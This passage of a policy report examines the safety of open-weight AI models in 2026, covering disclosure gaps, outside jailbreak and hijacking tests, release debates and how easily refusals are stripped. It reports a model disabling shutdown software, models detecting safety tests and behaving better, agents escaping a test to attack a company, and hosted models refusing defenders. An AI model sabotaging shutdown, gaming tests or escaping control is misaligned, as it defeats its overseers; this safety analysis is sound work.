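Chinese developers have also published less about how they would handle dangerous results. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in its December 2025 index, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. A framework is a company's written plan for what it will test and what it will do if the results are bad. Z.ai has since worked with Concordia AI to write one for open-weight models.

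### Untested or unpublished

A missing result can mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and kept the outcome private. SemiAnalysis's figure can't distinguish between the two, and a line of algebra makes it clear how little it constrains the answer. Let $t$ be the share of releases that the developer tested, and $q$ the share of tested releases for which it published a result. Then

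$$t \times q = 0.036$$

Developers published test results for 3.6% of their models. That figure fits equally well whether they tested only those models, all of their models, or any number in between.

The system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 mentions no safety evaluations, and outsiders have tried to work out whether DeepSeek ran none or ran some without disclosing them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek does test for dangerous capabilities before releases but doesn't tell outsiders. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. DeepSeek's public description of its training, which Arab 48 quotes from, refers to safety evaluations, attack tests and internal risk management, but doesn't tie any result to a model.

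DeepSeek has also published unflattering results before, such as R1's weak resistance to jailbreaks. It already had the question sets and grading method from that work, and reusing them on V3.2 would have taken little effort. So it probably ran some safety tests on V3.2. It is much less certain that DeepSeek tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, and a single anonymous claim isn't enough to settle that.

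Chinese companies do a good deal of testing for the state. To register with the country's internet regulator, a developer must submit a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The keyword list is based on 31 risk categories, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. The model must also give acceptable answers to a bank of sensitive questions, reportedly 20,000 to 70,000 of them. The regulator has received more than 6,000 filings, three of them from DeepSeek. A model can meet the registration requirements and still help someone write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

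Some outside testers publish results without saying which models they describe. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises the results. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but kept most of the detailed results anonymous. In another test, it found that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model, which it also did not name, rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit it. A business choosing between Qwen and GLM therefore can't tell from these results which models to avoid.

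Private testing can still protect the public if a bad result would stop the release. But outsiders can't check whether the tests were any good or happened before launch, and people who build on the model have to repeat the tests or do without the results. Secrecy also helps developers who did no testing, because outsiders can't distinguish them from careful developers who don't publish. According to Transformer, doubts about DeepSeek's testing also do political harm by strengthening the case of American companies that want to cut corners to stay ahead.

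One exception is a long assessment of frontier risks published by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. It covers five areas, including cyber offence and persuasion, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have kept updating it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The assessment studies AI risk in general and doesn't replace a developer's own pre-release results.

Z.ai did more before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, adds that Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks and evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners during the delay.

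### Outside tests of open models

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at the security company Cisco attacked eight of them. They sent each model 1,024 harmful prompts, each in a separate conversation, then tried longer conversations that might start innocently and work towards the harmful request. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers also checked whether the developers' technical reports and model cards addressed safety, so readers can compare what developers wrote with how their models behaved.

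| Model | Successful attacks, single message | Successful attacks, conversation | Developer's documents address safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | Yes |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | Yes |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | Yes |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | No |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | No |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | Yes |
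| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | No |

In conversations, attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average against the five models whose developers wrote about safety, and 86% of the time against the other three. Llama is the obvious exception to this pattern. Meta wrote about safety, but told developers that they were "in the driver seat" to adapt safety to their own use, and Llama resisted attacks about as badly as Qwen.

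Eight models are too few to put much weight on the pattern. Gemma has only a billion parameters, and a model that small may fail to give attackers what they want because it isn't very capable. Cisco also ran the tests with a product it sells, and the paper recommends that organisations buy such tools. Still, the results vary too much between models for openness alone to explain them. Anyone can download gpt-oss and Mistral Large 2, but attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Mistral Large 2.

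Open models did better in a test by the AI governance company Holistic AI. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that the open-weight MiniMax M2 gave safe responses more than 99% of the time and resisted every jailbreak, level with Claude 4.5 and slightly ahead of GPT-4.5 on jailbreaks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted only 42% of jailbreaks, and Alibaba's QwQ 32B only 32%. MiniMax and Moonshot are both among the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count, so a group's low disclosure rate is a poor guide to any one model in it. A perfect score also depends as much on the jailbreaks used as on the model.

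### GLM-5.2 and the wording of a request

The most informative outside tests are of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because two organisations tested it and their results seem at first to conflict. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July, about three weeks after the model. Z.ai had reported no results for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over a model working for someone else.

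CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, with its refusals intact. The first cyber test used 30 single requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its answers tended to be less detailed.

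GLM-5.2 never refused in the second cyber test, which used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. In each task, the model gets a version of V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks (those involving knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

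The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the difference. CAISI wrote its 30 requests to be unmistakably malicious, since many hacking tasks are also ordinary security work. The ExploitBench set-up doesn't identify the user as a criminal, and browser engineers and penetration testers do the same work professionally. SaferAI's tasks sound closer to ExploitBench than to CAISI's 30 requests. If so, both organisations found that GLM-5.2 refuses when the user states a malicious purpose and otherwise helps. CAISI reached much the same conclusion from its own two tests, writing that the safeguards "do not fully prevent assistance" when a request isn't framed as overtly malicious.

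However, CAISI's tests differed in format as well as wording. The 30 requests were single messages, while ExploitBench has the model use tools over many steps. A developer that trains refusals only on chat examples may end up with a model that refuses in chat but rarely does so as an agent. Giving the model the same exploit task with and without a stated criminal purpose would show whether wording or format explains the difference in refusals.

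Either way, this is weak protection, since a criminal has no reason to announce a criminal purpose. But a model that refused every exploit task would also refuse to help defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 after Hugging Face was breached in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calling this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

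CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct. The American models ran with their providers' filters on, as they do for the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for someone who had downloaded it. This fairly compares what users of each model would encounter, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Z.ai's refusal training and how much from the missing filters.

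GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking well. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried took it over. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. CAISI described the model's safeguards and security overall as "mixed".

That is a clear improvement on CAISI's 2025 results for three DeepSeek models. With public jailbreaks, those models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, an opinion article, cites five CAISI reports to argue that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak". The GLM-5.2 report doesn't fit that description very well.

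CAISI is part of the US government, which sees Chinese AI as a rival, and its work on Chinese models is part of the government's AI strategy. The US commerce secretary presented the 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Outsiders can rerun ExploitBench on the same weights, but CAISI keeps its cyber and biology safeguard questions private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. In this case, SaferAI's findings were harsher than CAISI's, so national bias probably doesn't explain the poor results.

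### Kimi K3, and models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The testers published their findings on 23 July, while the weights were still private. This gave Moonshot and the public a few days' warning, which outside testers rarely give for open-weight models.

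*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. The two institutes mainly measured ability, and K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. They gave no refusal rate and tested the American models with system-level safeguards turned off, so the assessment does not compare safeguards. It also does not establish whether K3 would refuse an openly criminal request, as GLM-5.2 usually did.

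Public assessments by Chinese groups are rarer. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on agents powered by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones with access to potentially dangerous tools. But when warned of an upcoming shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These tests measure whether a model acts against its user's wishes, which is a different problem from misuse, but the sensitivity to instructions resembles what CAISI saw in GLM-5.2.

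Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found the same in several Chinese models and reported that some changed their behaviour as a result. It scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% on a measure of this awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, outside testers' results will make it look safer than it is. This matters less for GLM-5.2's exploit tasks, because the model did the work anyway.

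Closed models have failures too. FAR.AI, one of the organisations that tested Inkling, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to comply with almost any harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why safety work is often thin

Lack of money limits the more expensive kinds of safety testing. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Casper and colleagues point out that tests involving tampering are particularly costly, because each one requires fine-tuning the model or altering it in some other way, and that there is little infrastructure for running them on thousands of models.

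But a lack of money is a poor explanation for missing basic tests, because they cost little. Alibaba is one of the richest technology companies in China, yet Cisco's researchers found nothing about safety in Alibaba's report on Qwen3. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Publishing the results of a test the company has already run costs almost nothing.

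Commercial pressure may be one reason developers release models before publishing safety results. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* explains that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to operate. This gives them a strong reason not to wait for a biologist's report. Of the 31 models with results in SemiAnalysis's count, 22 had none available at launch, as one would expect if companies launch first and test or write up later. This evidence is circumstantial, since no developer has said that it dropped a safety test to meet a launch date. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 also suggests that a loss-making company can delay a release by two weeks when it thinks the risk is serious.

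A shortage of expertise is a less well-supported explanation. Casper and colleagues note that there is little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. Even a willing developer may therefore not know how best to test for tampering, and a small team may well have no one who can judge a model's answers about virology. But Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Fangcun all do this kind of work in China, and the large companies could hire or consult people with the right expertise, so for them, at least, the shortage looks more like a matter of priorities.

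The best-supported explanation for the gaps in disclosure is that no law requires developers to fill them. Companies tend to do the safety work that the law requires. Chinese developers complete the regulator's long content tests, and reviewers for the December 2025 index commended them for content labelling and incident reporting, both of which are compulsory in China. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities or publish the results. The public record has the least information about these assessments.

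The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the US and EU approached. The timing suggests that the law had an effect, though these companies were also releasing more dangerous models by then. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits, so requiring companies to publish a plan may achieve little beyond publication. A legal duty is also not always necessary, since OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it for dangerous tasks and published the results without a law specifically requiring that test.

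MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese.

In China, the state can also discourage disclosure. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said they were all already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, and the company now promises there to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, takes this as a sign that even a willing company can publish only what the government allows.

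## Four views of what a developer owes before release

The law leaves most of these choices to developers, so each developer has to decide how much safety work is enough before it publishes weights. Four answers come up repeatedly in the 2026 debate, and many people accept parts of more than one.

### Release unless the model adds real risk

In July 2026, some officials in the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories, listed in Nvidia's copy, include Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days later, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to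 Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. Open weights let many organisations build on advanced models, keep the market competitive, and give customers control over their own data and tools.
2. Closed models are not safe just because they are closed. Outsiders can breach or misuse them, they can fail in ways nobody outside can detect, and relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.
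3. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
4. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, keeping a new one private removes its benefits without stopping an attacker.
5. Therefore, a developer should compare its model with what is already available and publish the weights unless the model adds real risk.

The points about competition, closed models and defence come from the letter. Its signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They wrote to policymakers and set no test for a developer to pass before release. The comparison with existing models comes from developers' decisions. Thinking Machines relied on it for Inkling, and OpenAI relied on it for gpt-oss.

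The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that is a poor standard for a release nobody can undo, because the first harm demonstrated might be a disaster. A test of added risk is easier to defend, since a developer can run it before publishing.

But comparing a new model with the best one already available sets a test that gets easier to pass with every release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss looks sensible but is "based on a moving target". Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one available, and each considers 5% immaterial. The tenth model is about 63% more useful to attackers than the original baseline, though nobody broke the rule. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI made the judgement without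 outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

### Hugging Face and the case for defence

The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, when staff turned to GLM-5.2 because hosted models wouldn't analyse the attack. CBS News reported that those hosted models included Claude Opus and Fable. According to SC Media, the company's own AI system had detected the intrusion, which included more than 17,000 actions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while hosted models refused to help its own investigators. Hugging Face now advises other companies to prepare before an attack by choosing and vetting a capable model they can run themselves.

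This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can block, but much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and signed the letter, has an interest in that broader conclusion. The case also doesn't justify poor safety training, since GLM-5.2 was useful here even though it usually refuses openly malicious requests.

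When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open one. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test, so the incident also supports the letter's point that closed models can fail badly.

Providers could meet part of the need without releasing weights. In an August 2026 blog post, *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tells security teams to apply for the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Approved teams can use a model called GPT-Daybreak-Blue for incident response and malware analysis. Approval in advance should prevent most lockouts. But the victim's logs would still leave its own systems, and if Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent its logs to the company whose agents had attacked it.

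### Withhold dangerous weights until tests show a margin of safety

The case for withholding starts from what a developer gives up by publishing:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's guardrails.
2. The developer can't monitor what people do with their copies.
3. Anyone can download the weights anonymously, so criminals and terrorists have access by default.
4. Nobody can withdraw the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.
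5. In some fields, a capable model may help attackers far more than defenders.
6. Therefore, a developer with a highly capable model should keep its weights private until it can show a margin of safety.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, makes the points about guardrails, monitoring and access, but its author doesn't support regulating open models today and calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the clearest example of attack being easier than defence. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks attackers also have the advantage in hacking.

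The argument for waiting is strong in large part because a developer cannot take back published weights. If it discovers after release that the model is dangerous, it has no remedy, whereas delaying a safe model by three months loses only those three months. Waiting achieves much less, though, if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

Some forecasters expect closed models to contain the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested in an exchange quoted in the forum post that by 2028 much stronger AI systems would probably discover a terrorist group using an open model to build a bioweapon. The post's author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of open-model users, which few AI leaders publicly support and no country could set up alone.

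Many people accept most of these premises, but very few publicly advocate the conclusion. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the campaign against open weights and found nobody who admitted to being one. Amodei and Brockman, the two executives whose warnings drew the most attention, have asked for other things.

In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes weights. His second concern is misuse and badly behaved models. He accepts that open weights may make these risks worse, but thinks banning US businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce them, since attackers are unlikely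 to be legitimate US businesses.

Amodei asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and says testing would have to be global, including in China.

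Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander notes that Amodei endorses only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If failing a test blocks release, mandatory testing could stop developers from releasing the strongest open models, even without a ban on all open weights. Amodei does suggest that new training methods might make open models safer, which could help them pass.

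His later proposals go further, but they mostly concern how companies build models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development. He also wants the US government to be able to halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

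In his August post, Brockman warned that open models were only a few months behind the frontier in hacking, and that one due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he linked to the launch page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. He urged defenders to fix their systems quickly, but did not ask for open weights to be withheld. OpenAI had signed the letter supporting open weights about three weeks earlier, although it gives its own strongest hacking capabilities only to defenders it trusts.

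In November, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This sounds closer to a case for withholding, and it would be a demanding rule for open weights because so few safeguards remain after a download. But Brockman and Altman are writing about the development of superintelligence and don't mention open weights. They want the first threshold to depend on "monitorability", which apparently means how well people can monitor the model itself, not whether a company can see what its users are doing.

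MacCarthy comes closest to the full conclusion. He wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, with a ban on any that fail, though he calls banning open models as such "a terrible idea". The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate users, because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people get models through hubs and cloud companies, which US law can reach, and that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground. That would probably keep it from casual users, but a determined group needs only one copy. MacCarthy accepts that controlling foreign servers would require cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

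The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harder line in *AI #179 Part 2*, where he headed one section "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that no law can both let people publish any open model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right if some open model will be able to cause a catastrophe that society's other defences can't prevent. People who favour openness mostly dispute that any model will be able to.

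### Rely less on refusals

Some researchers and developers think that arguments over whether to publish give too little attention to how developers build the model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Their reasoning is:

1. Refusals are not a durable safeguard, because people can remove them.
2. A model can't pass on dangerous knowledge that it never learned and can't work out.
3. Most attacks need something besides a model, such as a software flaw or a piece of DNA from a supplier, so other people have chances to stop them.
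4. Strong open models will keep appearing whatever any one developer decides.
5. Therefore, developers should put less of their effort into refusals and more into what the model learns, while they and governments strengthen society's defences.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper says a developer's first task is to choose the training data, before settling on the model's architecture. He reports that removing biohazard material from this data made a model about ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than earlier methods applied after pretraining. He calls this a proof of concept and says accurate filtering at a large scale is very hard.

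Filtering should work best where the danger depends on particular facts. Thinking Machines points to biology, where a model seems to learn many experimental protocols, conditions and results from specific documents. The company admits that a model that reasons well enough might work out what the filter removed. Hacking looks like a harder case, because the same skills make a model useful to programmers. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and the model got better at exploiting them than the company had intended.

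A team that only fine-tunes can choose a base model whose developer filtered the training data, if a suitable one exists, but otherwise refusals are most of what it can add. Refusals still work on people who run the model as released. MacCarthy argues that a safeguard shouldn't be left out just because someone could remove it, and that seems right. It makes sense for a developer to spend less on refusals if it has a better use for the money.

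Brockman gives the most practical advice on defences outside the model. He tells companies to give their security teams an AI agent, check internet-facing systems first, and work through their backlog of known flaws. When he tried this on his personal website, GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. His site is simple, though, and an old hospital network would be much harder to fix. In August, OpenAI published a letter asking frontier AI companies to provide model access, money and training to defenders, especially those who protect critical infrastructure with few resources.

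Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that someone with instructions for making a pathogen would still struggle to get the materials. That would help, but Amodei's worry about biology also applies here. Screening won't catch attackers if they can use widely available materials, and a vaccination campaign can't keep pace with monthly model releases.

Staged release is meant to give defenders more time. In the plan Thinking Machines describes, defenders first get early access to a hosted model so they can find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. The public gets monitored access next, and the weights are released last, if at all. Anthropic did something like the first stage when it gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.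 Each stage also gives more people who might misuse the model access to it, and Thinking Machines hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next.

### Scale duties to capability and share the costs

Any of these duties could be trivial for a large company and ruinous for a small one. Supporters of graduated duties try to avoid both that and a general exemption for small developers:

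1. What a model can do matters more to its risk than the size of the company that made it.
2. Developers currently judge their own releases by their own standards, and outsiders have to take their word for the result.
3. Imposing the most expensive tests on everyone would drive out small developers and leave the market to the largest companies.
4. Good tests, open datasets and stronger defences benefit many people who didn't pay for them.
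5. Therefore, duties should grow with a model's capability, and small developers should get help with the cost.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In the top tier, developers might offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a similar position in its comments on Anthropic's proposals. It finds the concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It wants rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone.

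Amodei's exemption fits this approach. He gives start-ups and universities as examples of developers of less capable models, which is usually right but could mislead. Z.ai, a loss-making company, built a model whose hacking ability worried the company enough to delay releasing the weights. A handful of people could also fine-tune a strong base model for almost nothing. A rule that exempts developers by revenue or spending would miss those who make a dangerous model cheaply.

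Sorting models into tiers by capability poses a practical problem because somebody has to test each model first. The obvious solution is to give every model a short, cheap set of tests and reserve expert trials for those that do well on dangerous tasks. A small developer with a weak model would then pay little, but one with a strong model might not be able to afford the expert trials.

Supporters have been less specific about who should help pay that bill. In the July letter, they ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Thinking Machines plans grants for outside safety work, and Casper says that managing the risks of open models will take a collective effort. This could all make testing cheaper, but none of it commits anyone to paying a biologist to examine a small company's model before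 release.

### Where the views fit together

The four positions conflict less than the public argument suggests. The table applies the reasoning of each to three kinds of model.

| View | Weak model, well behind others | Strong model that matches one already published | First open model with a dangerous new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless it adds risk | Publish | Publish after checking that it adds little | Hold back if the added risk is real |
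| Withhold until safe | Publish | Perhaps withhold | Withhold |
| Rely less on refusals | Publish | Filter the training data, then publish | Filter the data and let defenders prepare first |
| Scale duties to capability | Publish after basic tests | Test more thoroughly, with help for small developers | Apply the strictest conditions |

Almost nobody wants to keep a weak model private. People who consider only added risk should also be willing to hold back a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything available. The sharpest disagreement is over a strong model that matches one people can already download. Those who compare the two see little reason to wait, while those who want a margin of safety may think the earlier release was a mistake and another would make it worse.

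One developer can combine several of the views. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing models and chose not to rely on Inkling's refusals, and it now favours data filtering and staged access for stronger models. Amodei and the July letter's signatories agree that open weights widen access and that they increase competition in at least some uses. Both also say they want evidence from testing. A mandatory review could use added risk as its standard.

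The signatories and Amodei disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which favours release when the risks are uncertain. Amodei wants capable models tested before release, and thinks open weights are at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse.

### What divides them

How hard safeguards are to remove affects both whether to withhold a model and which safety work to do. Publishing a capable model would be much less risky if removing a safeguard took a skilled team months and a lot of computing, and developers would then have good reason to pay for that protection. A safeguard that anyone can remove in an afternoon deters only people who aren't trying very hard, so the developer has to judge the model as if it had no safeguard.

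People also disagree about how much risk a release adds, partly because they choose different comparisons. A new model may give an expert nothing that existing models don't, yet be cheaper or easier for a beginner to use. The added risk looks larger if the baseline is a web search than if it is last month's best open model.

The record of actual harm matters most to the July signatories, who want protections to follow demonstrated harms. If criminals rarely use open models, that supports the signatories' case for waiting. But developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so a short list of known cases could also mean investigators are missing many.

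One developer's restraint may have little effect if a competitor publishes an equivalent model a week later, though it might still give defenders a week to fix a serious flaw. A careless release can affect many people beyond the model's own users if thousands of people build on it and pass on its faults. Developers that expect their choice to influence others have more reason to wait and to do the safety work well.

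One reason to make the developer pay for testing is that it gets most of the commercial benefit from a release, while the victims of misuse may have no connection to it. But many people benefit from a free model, and a small non-profit that gives one away earns nothing from them. If it had to pay the full price of expert testing, it might stop publishing models, including safe ones.

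## How long safety training lasts once the weights are public

Users can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and for many models this now takes minutes. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data lasts longer as a safeguard, but an attacker who already had suitable data could undo it for less than $100 on the models researchers have tested.

### Why refusals come off so easily

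Refusal training mostly changes whether a model answers, with little effect on what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately in Meta's Llama 3 family. It tested knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves, and willingness to answer with 283 openly dangerous biology questions. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions while their refusals were in place. Removing the refusals raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed scores on the knowledge test.

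*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises two earlier findings that help explain this. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and it depends on a small part of the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes refusal as a kind of switch near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. On that account, the knowledge needed to answer those requests is stored elsewhere, so breaking the switch leaves that knowledge intact.

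### How cheap removal has become

Removing a model's refusals used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it, according to Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). Software automates the work and can finish in a few minutes.

Schwartz sells protection against this, but Financial Times reporters had a similar experience. They removed the guardrails from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). One programmer said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer therefore can't count on even a day before a modified version is in circulation.

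The $400 laptop is presumably enough only for small models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes substantial computing and expertise. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't alter the 405-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100 processors with their software, so they had to write separate code and use a compressed copy. But if one capable person does the work and publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it.

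Removing safety training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at other tasks. One method barely affected the quality of Llama's answers to harmless questions, though others cut it by 10 to 30 percentage points.

### Losing refusals by accident

A team can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, made both models substantially less safe, even though the data contained nothing harmful. Training on harmful examples reduced safety more.

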